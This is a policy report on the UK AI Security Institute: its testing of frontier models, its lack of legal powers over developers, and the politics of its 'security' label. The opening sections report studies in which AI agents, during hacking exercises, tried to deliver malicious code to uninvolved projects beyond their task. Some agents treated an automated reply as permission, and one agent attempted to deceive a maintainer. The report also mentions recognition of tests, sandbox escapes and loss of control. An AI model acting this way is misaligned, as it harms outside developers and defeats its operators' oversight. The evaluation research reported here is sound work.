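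*Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026) reported that Astra tried to deliver malicious code to an uninvolved project in 29% of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6% of runs and GPT-5.5 in none, though the researchers tested GPT-5.5 on fewer scenarios. Nobody had suggested such an attack to the models. Many runs ended while an agent was still struggling to create an account, so longer tests might have produced higher rates.

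The researchers examined Astra more closely in the ten scenarios that had most often led it to misbehave. In 82% of these runs, it asked the operator for permission to take a specific action. No human was there to answer, and the test software automatically told it to continue using its best judgement. Astra treated this as permission in 44% of runs, sometimes after noting that the message was automated. Its willingness to ask is a good sign, since the two older models never asked, but a developer can't rely on it if the model treats any reply as approval.

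When the researchers added a line to the instructions saying that anything not listed as in scope was out of scope, the number of runs with unsanctioned attacks fell from 26 of 50 to 4 of 49. This suggests that vague rules contributed to the behaviour, as they may have in July, but that an explicit rule doesn't always prevent it.

The main limitation is that Astra usually recognised the simulation. In the later tests, it wrote in 89% of runs that the results of its commands were fabricated, compared with 24% for Sol. Souly and colleagues think this awareness may have driven some of the attacks, so the rise from 6% to 29% does not necessarily mean Astra is less aligned. They had also switched off OpenAI's cyber safeguards, which would probably have blocked much of the behaviour. The attacks were still outside the task's scope, even in a simulation.

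In October, Järviniemi and colleagues extended the comparison to eight models. Their figures for Astra and Sol are slightly higher than those from September.

| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason given when it did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical barriers |
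| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical barriers |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 both scored zero, but GPT-5.5 mostly refrained from attacking because it predicted that the attack would be too difficult. It might behave worse if attacking were easier or if it were more capable. The figure for Opus 4.8 may be too low because the model ran out of working memory before finishing 153 of its 200 runs.

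Anthropic's newer models appeared much safer than Mythos 5, but they were also far more likely to raise the possibility that they were in an alignment test, which Mythos 5 did in only 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell how much of the improvement came from better alignment and how much from recognising the test.

The improvement looks smaller in Anthropic's own simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, where Mythos 5 took severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. Those two models had far lower rates in the institute's test. Both organisations found Mythos 5 to be the worst, so that ranking is fairly reliable. The percentages depend too much on the design of the test to predict how often a model would attack in real use.

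### A test for misuse that found misalignment

The July exercise was a capability evaluation, so the institute had removed the developers' safeguards and allowed internet access. These conditions also gave the agents an opportunity to overstep their task, and some did. Like the cheating results, the incident was evidence about tendencies the institute had not set out to measure.

The incident is hard to classify as a security problem or an alignment problem. The institute called it "a serious security incident", according to the law firm Pinsent Masons, but listed the later investigation under "Alignment" on its website. Both descriptions are reasonable. The distinction made little difference to the maintainer, because careful review was the right defence whether a criminal or an overstepping agent had written the malicious code. But it is crucial to an AI developer, because filters against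 misuse do not correct a model's own tendencies.

The result may apply only to hacking exercises. The institute had told the agents to hack something, and Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody asks the model to carry out a cyber-attack. Järviniemi and colleagues give the same caution about their own evidence, which comes only from hacking exercises. But developers and governments will keep running these exercises to measure the danger of misuse, so misalignment can still harm outsiders during the tests.

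A capability score measures only whether an agent completed its task, so the attempt to deceive the maintainer would count as another failed approach. The evidence of misalignment was in the agent's records, which staff examined because of an alert about network traffic.

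## What power does the institute have over developers and ministers?

The institute has no legal power to make a company hand over a model, so it can test a closed model before release only if the developer agrees. It also cannot make ministers act on its findings. In *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) call the institute highly effective but warn that its way of working, which depends on early access to the most advanced models, is under threat.

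### Access by agreement

By February 2024, the institute had begun testing models before their release. Late that year it tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 jointly with its US counterpart. The institute describes its later work with Anthropic and OpenAI as "ongoing voluntary collaborations". It announced a research memorandum with Google DeepMind in December 2025. In May 2026 it announced a partnership with Microsoft to test high-risk capabilities and safeguards and to research societal resilience.

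A willing developer can give the institute far more access than an ordinary customer gets. OpenAI let it test GPT-6 Astra with the model's cyber safeguards switched off, and the institute's Red Team has attacked the monitors that AI companies use internally to watch their own models. But the developer also decides how much to share, so it can weaken a test considerably without refusing to allow it. The institute had only eight days with Claude Opus 4.5 and could not see GPT-5's reasoning.

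Developers get expert testing in return. In June 2026 Baroness Lloyd, a minister, told the House of Lords that companies including Anthropic and OpenAI had strengthened their safeguards because of the institute's findings (transcript republished by Parallel Parliament, 2026).

The institute doesn't need a developer's permission to test open models. In the summer of 2026 it found that two of them, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, were about as good at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. If that gap persists, the institute could learn roughly what a withheld model can do by waiting about half a year for an open model to catch up. It would learn little about the withheld model's alignment this way, because equally capable models may behave very differently.

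### The models that companies withheld

In spring 2026, Anthropic gave the institute access to Claude Mythos Preview. Lord Tarassenko told the House of Lords that no other government body outside the United States had received the model for safety testing. That September, the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had declined to submit a successor, Claude Mythos 5.1, to the institute, although it had given access to similar US organisations.

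Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September for approved partners only, and reportedly refused to give the institute access before release. According to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, this was the first time the institute had missed pre-release tests of an Anthropic model. Ruberry (2026) also reported the refusal in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*.

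Anthropic declined to comment, according to Minval Politika's *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*, a detailed Russian-language account of the newspaper's report. A British government source feared that the institute would no longer receive the newest models. Some officials suspected, without confirmation, that the US administration had asked Anthropic to withhold this model.

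Their suspicion had some basis, because in June the US government had temporarily barred foreigners from using Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models after officials found a way around the safeguards. British officials were worried about losing access before the September refusal, and the Cabinet Office had ordered an urgent assessment of the risks.

Ed Davey, leader of the Liberal Democrats, raised the report in Parliament on 9 September. Burnham agreed that AI posed "risks to our national security" but said it could also help keep people safer, according to LBC's *PM acknowledges AI ‘risks’*. The Cabinet Office said the institute was still working closely with Anthropic and had tested GPT-6 Astra the previous week, before its public release. This was a fair reply to anyone who thought access had collapsed, but the Cabinet Office didn't explain what the government would do if a company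 kept refusing access.

By 25 September, OpenAI was also reportedly planning to withhold a new model from the institute, and Anthropic had declined to share one for the second time in a month, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security Institute* (Kelly, 2026). Kelly also describes a reported White House request for US testers to go first.

If the institute has to wait, it may still get to test the models eventually. Its October investigation of the July incident included results for Mythos 5.1, so it evidently had access to that model by then. But testing after release is less useful, because people may already be relying on the model before anyone finds a fault. Giving priority to US testers also puts more of the work on a smaller organisation. The institute's US counterpart has about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of the British budget,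 according to an Associated Press report carried by WSOC-TV.

### The law that ministers promised

In July 2025 an MP asked whether the technology secretary planned to give AISI statutory powers. Feryal Clark, then a minister in his department, replied that existing regulators should deal with most AI systems "at the point of use". That October, Baroness Lloyd gave much the same answer when asked about binding regulatory functions for AISI, but she included "risks from autonomous systems" among the subjects it studied. Neither minister offered new powers or explicitly ruled them out.

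Regulation at the point of use means, for example, that a medical regulator checks the AI tools doctors use. It suits a tool that gives bad medical advice, but not a model that sabotages research inside the company that built it, because that harm could begin before the model has any outside users for a regulator to protect.

Labour's 2024 election manifesto promised something closer to what that case requires: "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models", as quoted in oliritchie's blog post *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*. Lord Watson, a Labour peer, told the Lords in June 2026 that the government had repeated the commitment in the 2024 King's Speech, which set out the government's planned laws. There was still no bill almost two years later, and he asked why ministers had dropped the policy.

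The King's Speech of May 2026 instead included a bill to let businesses test new products in controlled conditions. When Lord Harper, a Conservative, pressed for the reasons for the change, Lloyd said that AI has many uses and that regulators understand the risks in their own sectors. This is a reasonable argument against a single regulator for every use of AI, but it doesn't explain why ministers had abandoned rules for a few developers.

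Putting the institute on a statutory footing could protect it from ministers, give it power over developers, or both. Tarassenko was mainly concerned with protecting it from ministers. He warned that a future British government with Trump's views on AI could repurpose or close the institute overnight. He had drafted a bill to make it an independent body that would test models before and after release and advise the government and Parliament. The bill failed to win a place in the ballot that decides which members get parliamentary time for their own bills.

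Ministers moved the institute to the Cabinet Office in July, showing how easily they could reorganise it. Its role stayed the same, but no law guaranteed this.

A duty to advise Parliament would also have made a practical difference. On 7 September the Business and Trade Committee (2026), a group of MPs, wrote to Henry de Zoete, one of the institute's directors, to ask for an urgent meeting. The committee had first asked in July, and it complained that nobody had confirmed the request for almost two months.

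Other politicians wanted more control over developers. Baroness Alexander, a Labour peer, asked in the June debate whether the government would make testing compulsory before companies deploy high-risk systems. In September Onwurah asked the AI minister whether voluntary commitments were still enough or whether he was considering legal requirements. Darren Jones, a former Cabinet Office minister, called for a treaty to regulate the development of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.

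### Would legal powers help?

Compulsory access is much easier to argue for now than it was in June. During the Lords debate, Lord Young, a Conservative, argued that Anthropic's decision to send Mythos to the institute proved that companies have a commercial incentive to take safety seriously. Within three months, Anthropic had declined to submit a later version. Whatever its reasons, a voluntary arrangement may fail when the government most wants to see a model.

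Watson argued that a more profit-driven company might release a dangerous model that Anthropic would have held back. Stuart Harvey, a technology executive, told ITPro that AI companies were unlikely to open themselves to scrutiny voluntarily, and suggested making transparency a condition of operating in the UK (*AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*).

Depending on companies' goodwill might also make the institute reluctant to criticise them. Its published work shows little sign of this, and includes embarrassing findings about both Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. But people move between the government and the companies. Onwurah also asked how the government had assessed conflicts of interest before letting Matt Clifford remain chair of ARIA, one of the Alignment Project's funders, while he took a senior role at Anthropic.

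The case for keeping the institute a research partner is that companies may give it more access than they would give a regulator. A company facing a regulator may send its lawyers and disclose the minimum, but it may let a partner's researchers switch off safeguards, talk to its engineers and test systems it doesn't sell. The institute can also investigate questions that have no agreed standard, because it doesn't have to pass or fail anyone.

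Opponents of regulation had other worries. Young expected red tape to favour large companies that could afford compliance departments. Lord Markham, a Conservative, feared that Britain would fall behind in a winner-takes-all race. These objections apply more strongly to broad regulation of AI than to requiring a handful of very large developers to submit their models for testing.

*The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) describes the institute as "treading a delicate path" as calls for regulation grow, while it keeps Britain in touch with developments in the US and China. If ministers pursue a narrow AI safety bill, the Tony Blair Institute wants them to use it to build regulatory capacity and improve scientific understanding of the risks. That would let the research continue and give it a legal basis.

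The United States is the biggest obstacle to compulsory access. If Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 for its own reasons, a British law might lead it to grant access. But if the US government had asked it to withhold the model, the company would face conflicting demands from two governments and would probably comply with its own. A developer could also keep a model out of the British market, and would lose little by doing so if only a few selected partners could use the model anyway.

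A narrow duty still looks worthwhile, because companies would know what is expected of them and would find it harder to pass off a refusal as routine. A separate regulator could enforce the duty while the institute remained a scientific tester, so its researchers would not have to punish the companies they work with. This arrangement would not guarantee access to every American model, and ministers should not suggest that it would.

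### From reporting evidence to recommending standards

The institute has more direct access to ministers than to developers. On 15 August 2025 the government named Jade Leung, then the institute's chief technology officer, as the prime minister's AI adviser. According to *Appointment of Jade Leung as the Prime Minister’s AI adviser* (2025), she would report directly to the prime minister and the technology secretary and split her time between Downing Street and the institute.

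This gave one of the institute's most senior people regular access to Keir Starmer, then prime minister, but access is only limited evidence of what he did with her advice. The announcement emphasised the benefits of AI and economic growth as well as preparation for AI's effects, so the job was much broader than warning about loss of control.

The institute was still careful not to tell ministers what to do when it published its Frontier AI Trends Report in December 2025. It presented the findings as data for decision-makers, not as policy recommendations, as Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body* pointed out.

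The institute went further on 12 October 2026, when it published *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*. The post gives the institute's view of the challenges facing AI companies and the technical practices they most urgently need, and explains how the institute will work with industry and others to develop those practices. *AISI outlines priorities to tackle frontier AI evaluation gaps* (Daws, 2026) describes the post as technical guidance on gaps that appear while companies train and evaluate their models.

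No company has to follow this guidance. If ministers later want to write rules, though, it could give them a technical starting point that did not come from the companies. Companies might also be more willing to adopt a practice they had helped the institute develop. But they may resist any practice that would expose or delay their products, and the institute cannot overrule them.

### What the directors told the prime minister

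The directors, De Zoete and Burnikell, wrote more urgently in a four-page letter dated 29 November 2026, which Downing Street published the next day. According to a detailed summary by Inc. Russia, they drew on three years of the institute's research and on data from OpenAI, Anthropic and independent research organisations.

The directors' argument begins with AI companies' use of AI to build new models. As models take over more of this work, they may write more code and run more experiments than people can check. Companies would then have to hand some of the checking to other AI systems, and any errors those systems missed could affect the next generation of models. In the extreme case, known as recursive self-improvement, an AI system develops a more powerful successor by itself, and that successor develops another. The directors thought partial automation was already dangerous, so their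 warning applies even if AI systems never work entirely alone.

The directors were much more confident about some parts of the argument than others.

| Claim | Confidence | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| AI already does much of the work in AI research | High, though they acknowledged that the companies had supplied many of the figures | Measurements by Anthropic and OpenAI |
| This could speed up progress substantially, perhaps as early as 2027 | Low on the date and the size of the effect | Recent growth in the use of AI for research |
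| Current safety techniques have "significant limitations" | High | The institute's tests, and the lack of reliable evidence that the techniques will work on much more capable systems |
| Capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to control them | They believed this but were "highly uncertain" | An inference from the other three claims |

Anthropic reported that its Claude models did most of the work, under human supervision, in 26% of its research tasks in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of its research work involved significant use of AI. The company had not recorded any case of AI developing a new model fully autonomously.

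The average OpenAI researcher was managing almost six eight-hour days' worth of work by AI agents every day, up from about half a day's worth at the start of the year. At OpenAI's list prices, the agents' work in September would have cost about twice as much as the researchers' pay, not counting shares.

These figures are good evidence that companies are using far more AI in their research, but weaker evidence that the research is going faster. Agents may spend much of their time on experiments that a person would sensibly have skipped. OpenAI also has a reason to use its own products heavily, since running them presumably costs it less than the list price.

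De Zoete and Burnikell acknowledged that they did not know when progress would speed up or by how much. They also acknowledged that a shortage of computing power or new training data could slow it down, as could models' inability to interpret ambiguous results.

A separate study, *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development* (Sarma, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), supports the first part of their argument but not all of it. It found that AI systems were already automating significant parts of AI research. Several leading companies reported that AI wrote most of their new code, but no company had disclosed a system that set its own research agenda or designed its own successor. It was also unclear how much AI was speeding up the work, because companies did not report this systematically.

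The institute's own data on hacking adds some support. ITPro reports that by February 2026 the length of cyber task a model could complete alone was doubling in under five months, down from eight. Unlike the figures on research, these results do not depend on a developer's account of its own staff. But they measure progress at hacking, not whether AI caused that progress by helping to build the models.

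The claim about safety techniques is the best supported. Head Topics' *KI-Watchdog warnt vor selbstentwickelnden Nachfolgern*, a summary of a German news report, reports that the directors also wrote that no known method could completely ensure that models act as their developers intend. The institute had made a similar point in its research agenda 18 months earlier, but the evidence that much more capable systems might arrive soon was new.

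De Zoete and Burnikell also pointed out that AI companies increasingly use their most powerful models internally for months before releasing them, and may never release some of them. The existing access agreements may not solve this problem, because tests shortly before a public launch would come too late for such models or never happen. The directors argue that the greatest danger comes from AI systems working inside the companies, where outsiders see the least.

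### What Burnham announced

On 30 November Burnham appeared before the Liaison Committee, a group of senior MPs who question the prime minister. He read out the directors' conclusion, including their uncertainty. He used stronger language himself, saying that the world was approaching a "dangerous tipping point". 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, published the next day, repeats his phrase but omits the directors' words "highly uncertain".

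Burnham called for international agreement on four guardrails:

- **Control:** AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and intervene.
- **Transparency:** developers are open about the risks and report incidents quickly.
- **Independent checks:** outside experts can verify that developers are managing the risks.
- **Public benefit:** AI serves purposes such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of people who would misuse it.

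The first guardrail puts alignment and loss of control at the top of the government's foreign policy on AI. Officials had left both out of their February 2025 press release on the renaming. Burnham wants the G20 to adopt the principles in a "Manchester Compact" when Britain chairs the group in 2027.

Most of these plans do not bind anyone yet.

| Measure | Position on 1 December 2026 | What it requires of AI developers |
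|---|---|---|
| Four guardrails | A British proposal | Nothing yet |
| Manchester Compact | An aim for the G20 summit in November 2027 | Nothing yet |
| AI cabinet committee, chaired by Burnham | Announced | Nothing, because it coordinates ministers |
| International standards from the institute | Promised for discussion before the G20 meeting in Miami | Nothing yet |
| Tests and expertise from the institute | An offer to companies and other governments | Nothing, because companies may decline |
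| Another £500 million in the Budget | Shared between frontier AI testing, cyber defence and the protection of public services | Nothing |
| Cyber Security and Resilience Bill | Not yet law | No general duty to submit models for testing |

The bill is the only item that would create new legal duties, and those duties concern cyber security. It would tighten the rules for essential services such as hospitals and water suppliers, extend them to data centres and IT providers, and require organisations to report serious attacks within 24 hours. It might limit the damage from a hostile or misaligned AI system, but it would not let the institute inspect one.

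The institute's standards are the most immediate test of Burnham's plans. According to Inc. Russia, the directors described the standards as voluntary and intended to publish drafts within weeks. The drafts would cover how companies monitor their most advanced models, how open they are about automated research and how they manage risk. Companies now decide for themselves how much danger is acceptable, and outsiders often cannot check whether they keep to their own limits. As of 1 December, the institute had not published the drafts.

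Outsiders could use voluntary standards to decide what to look for, but independent experts still need access to check it. Burnham has only asked companies for transparency. The third guardrail therefore depends on the companies' goodwill, which failed in September, unless ministers introduce the legislation Labour promised or persuade other governments to impose a requirement.

Persuading other governments will be difficult. According to The Straits Times, Burnham acknowledged that the world could not wait until the November 2027 summit to act. Trump has dismissed the need for international guardrails, and without American support a G20 agreement would do little to constrain most of the leading developers. Britain can still offer other countries the institute's expertise, which might make independent testing more common even without a treaty.

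On the day Burnham spoke to the committee, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said his company would delay the next stage of work on its latest model by six weeks to make the model safer. Burnham had phoned him two days earlier to ask about the risks, but there is no evidence that the call or the letter led to the delay. Neither the prime minister nor the institute had the power to order it.

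## Did the security label protect or constrain the work?

The institute's directors sent their warning about loss of control 21 months after ministers renamed it the AI Security Institute, a name that suggests espionage and hacking. Some people think the word "security" protected the research politically. Others think it pushed the institute towards threats from malicious people, and that research on misalignment survived in spite of it. It is also possible that the name mattered very little, because money, staff and the behaviour of AI models determined what the institute studied.

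### Three explanations

On the day of the renaming, Transformer's *The AI Security era has begun* described the change as a refocus on catastrophic risks rather than a retreat from them. When the institute was founded, people worried about bias and people worried about catastrophe both used the term "AI safety". Transformer argued that sharing the term made progress harder, because US Republicans would reject a whole package of measures over one part they disliked. It said the government might save the other measures by dropping the part least likely to succeed and calling the rest "security". In Transformer's view, though, the main motive was to please Donald Trump.

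Economic growth gave ministers their own reason to accept the work. In the February 2025 written statement on AISI, they described their plan to make Britain rich through AI and said none of it was possible "unless we can mitigate the risks that AI presents". On this view, a government that cares mostly about growth will still pay for research into dangerous AI, as long as the research sounds like a way to protect the investment.

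The opposite view is that the label constrained the work. GovInsider's *UK pivots from preventive to defensive stance with rebranded AI institute* expresses this view in its headline. A preventive body studies how to build systems that will not go wrong, which includes alignment research, while a defensive one focuses on identifying and stopping attackers. TechRadar's *UK renames AI Security Institute, drops "safety" in pivot to cybersecurity* predicted a "definite shift towards cybersecurity". Khlaaf (2025), in *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition*, feared that scrutiny would be "piecemeal or superficial".

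The institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, and ministers argued that the new name changed little, though they had an interest in reassuring people. Someone with less at stake could agree, because renaming the institute doesn't replace its researchers or affect the systems they test.

| Explanation | What it predicts | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| The label protected the work | Research on loss of control gets money and survives political changes, and ministers defend it as security | The work did just as well under the old name, or ministers defend it on other grounds |
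| The label constrained the work | Hacking and crime crowd out alignment, secrecy increases and social harms disappear | Research on alignment grows, and the institute publishes findings that involve no human attacker |
| The label made little difference | The agenda follows budgets, recruitment and what new models can do | A sharp change soon after February 2025 that nothing else explains |

### Money and staff

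The published budget figures range from £66 million to £360 million, mostly because they cover different periods.

| Year | Money | Research staff |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | £100 million to start the taskforce | 14 |
| 2024 | No separate annual figure | 23 recruits by February, more than 30 researchers by May |
| 2025 | £240 million in the June Spending Review | No separate figure |
| 2026 | £66 million a year, and a further £120 million promised in October | More than 100 technical staff |

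The £240 million figure comes from Civil Service World's *Spending Review*. Spending reviews set budgets for several years, so the £66 million annual budget is probably one year's share of that sum, which would last about three years and eight months at that rate. Mint's *AI oversight* gives both figures in one sentence, which makes them look like separate sums. The Associated Press comparison with the American institute, carried by WSOC-TV, also implies an annual budget of roughly £60 million.

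The £360 million appears in a New York Times report that The Indian Express republished in May 2026. It is probably a total since 2023, made up of the £240 million and earlier spending. It can't include the £120 million promised in October 2026, after the report was published, although adding that to the £240 million also happens to give £360 million.

HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) does not specify the period the extra £120 million covers. The money would raise the annual budget by about 60% if spread over three years, or nearly triple it if spent in one.

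The staff figures are also less precise than they look. The figure of 14 researchers comes from a ministerial answer on Parallel Parliament about the taskforce that preceded the institute. The New York Times reported that the institute had "roughly 100 employees", while AISI claims more than 100 technical staff and lists its policy, operations and strategy teams separately. The newspaper may have counted only the technical staff.

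These figures don't show how much the institute spends on alignment. The institute was already growing quickly before the renaming, with its research staff roughly doubling between autumn 2023 and May 2024. Its research staff then roughly tripled over the next two years. The £240 million Spending Review settlement came four months after the renaming, which fits the idea that the security label protected the work. But the money was part of a £2 billion allocation for the AI Opportunities Action Plan, the government's growth programme, so the institute may have received it because ministers had already decided to fund that plan.

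### What the institute has published

AISI's blog lists 97 posts up to 26 October 2026, 25 from before the renaming and 72 from after. The table below counts each post under one subject, based on its title and the short summary beneath it rather than the institute's own tags, which many posts lack. Posts that cover several subjects go in the last row. Posts about a partnership or grant go under their subject if they have a single clear one.

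| Main subject | Before 14 February 2025 | After |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of control and alignment | 1 (4%) | 18 (25%) |
| Cyber-attack and cyber defence | 1 (4%) | 9 (13%) |
| Other misuse, and safeguards against it | 1 (4%) | 11 (15%) |
| Effects on people and society | 2 (8%) | 8 (11%) |
| Testing methods and tools | 7 (28%) | 14 (19%) |
| General news and mixed subjects | 13 (52%) | 12 (17%) |
| Total | 25 | 72 |

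On this count, loss of control went from almost nothing to the largest single subject. But that result depends heavily on how some doubtful cases are classified. Four of the 18 loss-of-control posts are about hacking tests or sandbox escapes: the post on cheating, the July incident report, the September results for GPT-6 Astra, and SandboxEscapeBench. They count as loss of control here because their main finding or concern was what an agent might do against its operators' wishes. If they counted as cyber, loss of control would lead cyber by only 14 posts to 13.

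Two more posts may not belong in the loss-of-control count. The institute files the one on the Alignment Project's grants under "Organisation", and the one on its study of what an agent could learn about its testing environment under "Engineering". Without them, the count falls to 12 posts, or 17%.

Three posts from the earlier period are also hard to classify. The template for an "inability" safety case counts as cyber because its worked example is about hacking. The February 2025 post on safety cases and a set of interviews about automating AI research count as mixed. Moving all three to loss of control would raise the earlier total to four posts, or 16%. On the classification least favourable to growth, the share therefore barely changed, though the number of posts still tripled and the later period was longer.

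Under any reasonable classification, though, loss of control did not shrink as a subject after the renaming.

All nine blog posts that are mainly about what models can do in cyber-attack or defence appeared after 19 February 2026. They are among the 36 posts published since then, and there are none among the 36 posts from March 2025 to that date. Some posts are undated, but the list runs from newest to oldest, so they can be placed roughly. The shift towards cybersecurity that TechRadar described did appear on the blog, but about a year late.

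During that second period, models became much better at hacking. According to the New York Times report, the institute found in the spring of 2026 that models from Anthropic and OpenAI could complete a 32-step attack on a corporate network in far less than the roughly 20 hours a skilled person needs. The institute would probably have written about that whatever its name was. The delay isn't conclusive, because research takes time. In the May 2025 agenda, AISI had already planned to build the kind of practice networks it wrote about the following March.

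### Why posts are a poor measure of effort

A blog post may represent an afternoon's work or a year's work by a large team. In a tally of posts, the announcement of a partnership with Australia counts as much as RepliBench.

The count also misses more work in some areas than in others. It misses much of the institute's theoretical research, because the alignment team published its research agenda and its work on debate elsewhere. It probably misses even more of the work on weapons. Chemical and biological risks have been among the institute's priorities from the start, but the only two posts it files under "Chem-Bio" appeared on the same day in October 2026. Cyber work was also well under way long before it dominated the blog. By May 2025, the institute had built more than 80 automated cyber evaluations and was using teams of specialists to find out how far a model could get with expert help.

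A subject's share of the blog depends partly on how freely the institute can write about it. Alignment is fairly easy to publish on, since a study of sabotage in an imaginary company gives little help to a criminal, whereas a detailed test of weapons knowledge might help one. A count of blog posts could therefore easily overstate the share of effort that goes into loss of control.

### Secrecy and social harms

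People who think the label constrained the work can point to the agenda's warning that the institute could not publish the full scope of its methods and objectives. The New York Times reported that the institute shares much of its research only with certain government agencies and companies. The institute has also published no new replication scores since those for summer 2025.

The institute was already withholding sensitive results in 2024, when it still had "safety" in its name. The evidence on whether secrecy has increased since then is mixed. The institute published about two posts a month before the renaming and about three and a half afterwards, but the number of posts per researcher fell by roughly half. That might reflect greater secrecy, though larger organisations also tend to have more people whose work never appears on a blog.

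Some of the institute's publications are hard to reconcile with a security culture that hides failures. The institute disclosed the July 2026 incident within about a week of discovering it, and it published its Kimi K3 results even though Peter Kyle had said in Munich that such findings would stay private.

Khlaaf's fear of superficial scrutiny doesn't fit the public record well either. By May 2026 the institute had found major gaps in the safeguards of every leading model it had tested, according to the New York Times. But Khlaaf was mainly concerned with military uses of AI. The institute's work with the defence laboratory is not public, so outsiders can't tell whether it is rigorous.

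The best evidence that the security label constrained the work is the institute's treatment of social harms. Transformer quotes Politico's comparison of the institute's website before and after the renaming. The institute had changed "societal impacts" to "societal resilience" and removed references to "unequal outcomes" and to AI "harming individual welfare". It no longer gave "public accountability" as a reason for testing models, and now referred to keeping the public "safe and secure". These edits appeared with the new name, so neither recruitment nor progress in AI can easily explain them.

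The changes in wording were narrower in practice than they sound, since much of the institute's work on society continued. Ministers explicitly excluded bias, but they could have done so without renaming the institute, so the new remit may have constrained it rather than the new label.

In a Commons debate in May 2026, recorded in Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*, the Labour MP Anneliese Dodds said the institute's analysis of models before release had not prevented Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, from producing over three million sexualised images. She was arguing for compulsory vetting of models. The institute can't block a release under its present powers, so a broader name alone would not have stopped Grok, even if this sounds like the kind of harm to individuals that a security body would overlook. The minister who answered her pointed to laws that already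 made some of the images illegal.

### Threats with and without an attacker

The security label might also constrain the work more subtly, if the institute keeps studying loss of control but treats it as a kind of attack. The institute's agenda lists the US government and national security agencies among the main audiences for its findings, and these readers are likely to ask for results they can use against an adversary. The institute's blog has 20 posts about hacking and other misuse and 18 about loss of control.

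The October 2026 funding package has a similar balance. techUK's *Budget Bytes* (2026), an analysis by the trade association for British technology companies, puts the total for AI security at more than £415 million. Of this, £120 million goes to the institute, £165 million to a new programme on biological threats, and £130 million to two cyber defence schemes. HM Treasury said the package was needed to resist "cyber, biological and emerging AI-enabled threats", which suggests more concern about people using AI than about AI acting alone.

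The Budget also included £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit to investigate and respond to "rogue agentic incidents", according to Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026). The government was using the word "security" for a danger that may have no human attacker, although critics in February 2025 had assumed that the word required one.

The new unit weakens the argument that a security label leaves no room for work on misalignment, but it fits GovInsider's contrast between prevention and defence, because its job is to deal with rogue agents after an incident. It has £40 million, more than the £27 million in the Alignment Project, which aims to prevent such failures. Although the two sums may cover different periods, ministers seem to find it easier to fund responses to misaligned systems than basic research on how to align them.

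### What ministers were protecting

The growth of the Alignment Project from £15 million to £27 million is some evidence that the security label protected the work. At the launch in 2025, Kyle connected alignment research with national security, but by February 2026 the emphasis had shifted to AI adoption. According to Computer Weekly's *UK AI alignment project gets OpenAI and Microsoft boost*, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, called trust "one of the biggest barriers to AI adoption" and said that alignment research "tackles this head-on".

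This was an argument about growth, and it would have worked equally well for an AI Safety Institute, since companies won't use an agent that ignores its instructions. Ministers also combined the growth and security arguments. Asked in Parliament whether the government's models of frontier risks were adequate, Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, replied that the institute worked with the national security community to ensure AI "delivers on its potential for UK growth". It is unclear whether growth or security mattered more to the people who control the budget.

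Other politicians did adopt the security argument. In March 2026 Narayan answered a parliamentary question about research into AI's ability to evade human control and models' tendency to take misaligned actions. Parliament recorded the question under the heading "National Security". The question did not set policy, but it shows that someone in Parliament considered misalignment a national security subject, as we would expect if the security label protected the work.

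The institute's survival is more ambiguous evidence that the new label protected it. Since the renaming, it has outlasted two technology secretaries, a prime minister and the department it belonged to. But it had already survived a bigger change with "safety" in its name, when Labour replaced the Conservatives in 2024.

It also helped in 2026 that the same minister was responsible for AI before and after the reorganisation. According to Raconteur's *Does Burnham’s AI gamble risk UK tech ambition?*, Andy Burnham promoted Narayan, a junior minister under Keir Starmer, to attend cabinet. The Cabinet Office did not present the institute's move as a security measure, but announced it alongside plans to use more AI in the civil service, under a new structure meant to put the government's priorities at the centre.

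The label also failed to protect some things. In the week of the renaming, Kyle told The Times that he was confident Trump would not oppose a British law requiring the leading companies to submit their models for testing, as Transformer reported, but that law never came. The new name also didn't guarantee access to American models, as the institute found in September 2026. If ministers chose the word "security" partly to please Washington, it gained them little on either the law or access.

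### The pull of people and events

If the name made little difference, the institute's agenda should have changed when its staff or the models changed, and several examples fit this. The institute had begun work on safety cases and AI control before February 2025, and the teams it advertised for that March continued the same research. The July 2026 incident then led to at least three posts that nobody could have planned a year earlier.

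Pay also affects the institute's research. Staff below senior leadership can earn up to £145,000 a year, according to the New York Times, and some have turned down offers worth millions from AI companies. Losing specialists, as the alignment team did to Resolution in 2026, can change a research programme more than a new name does. Hogarth warned that civil servants also leave when governments restructure departments at random.

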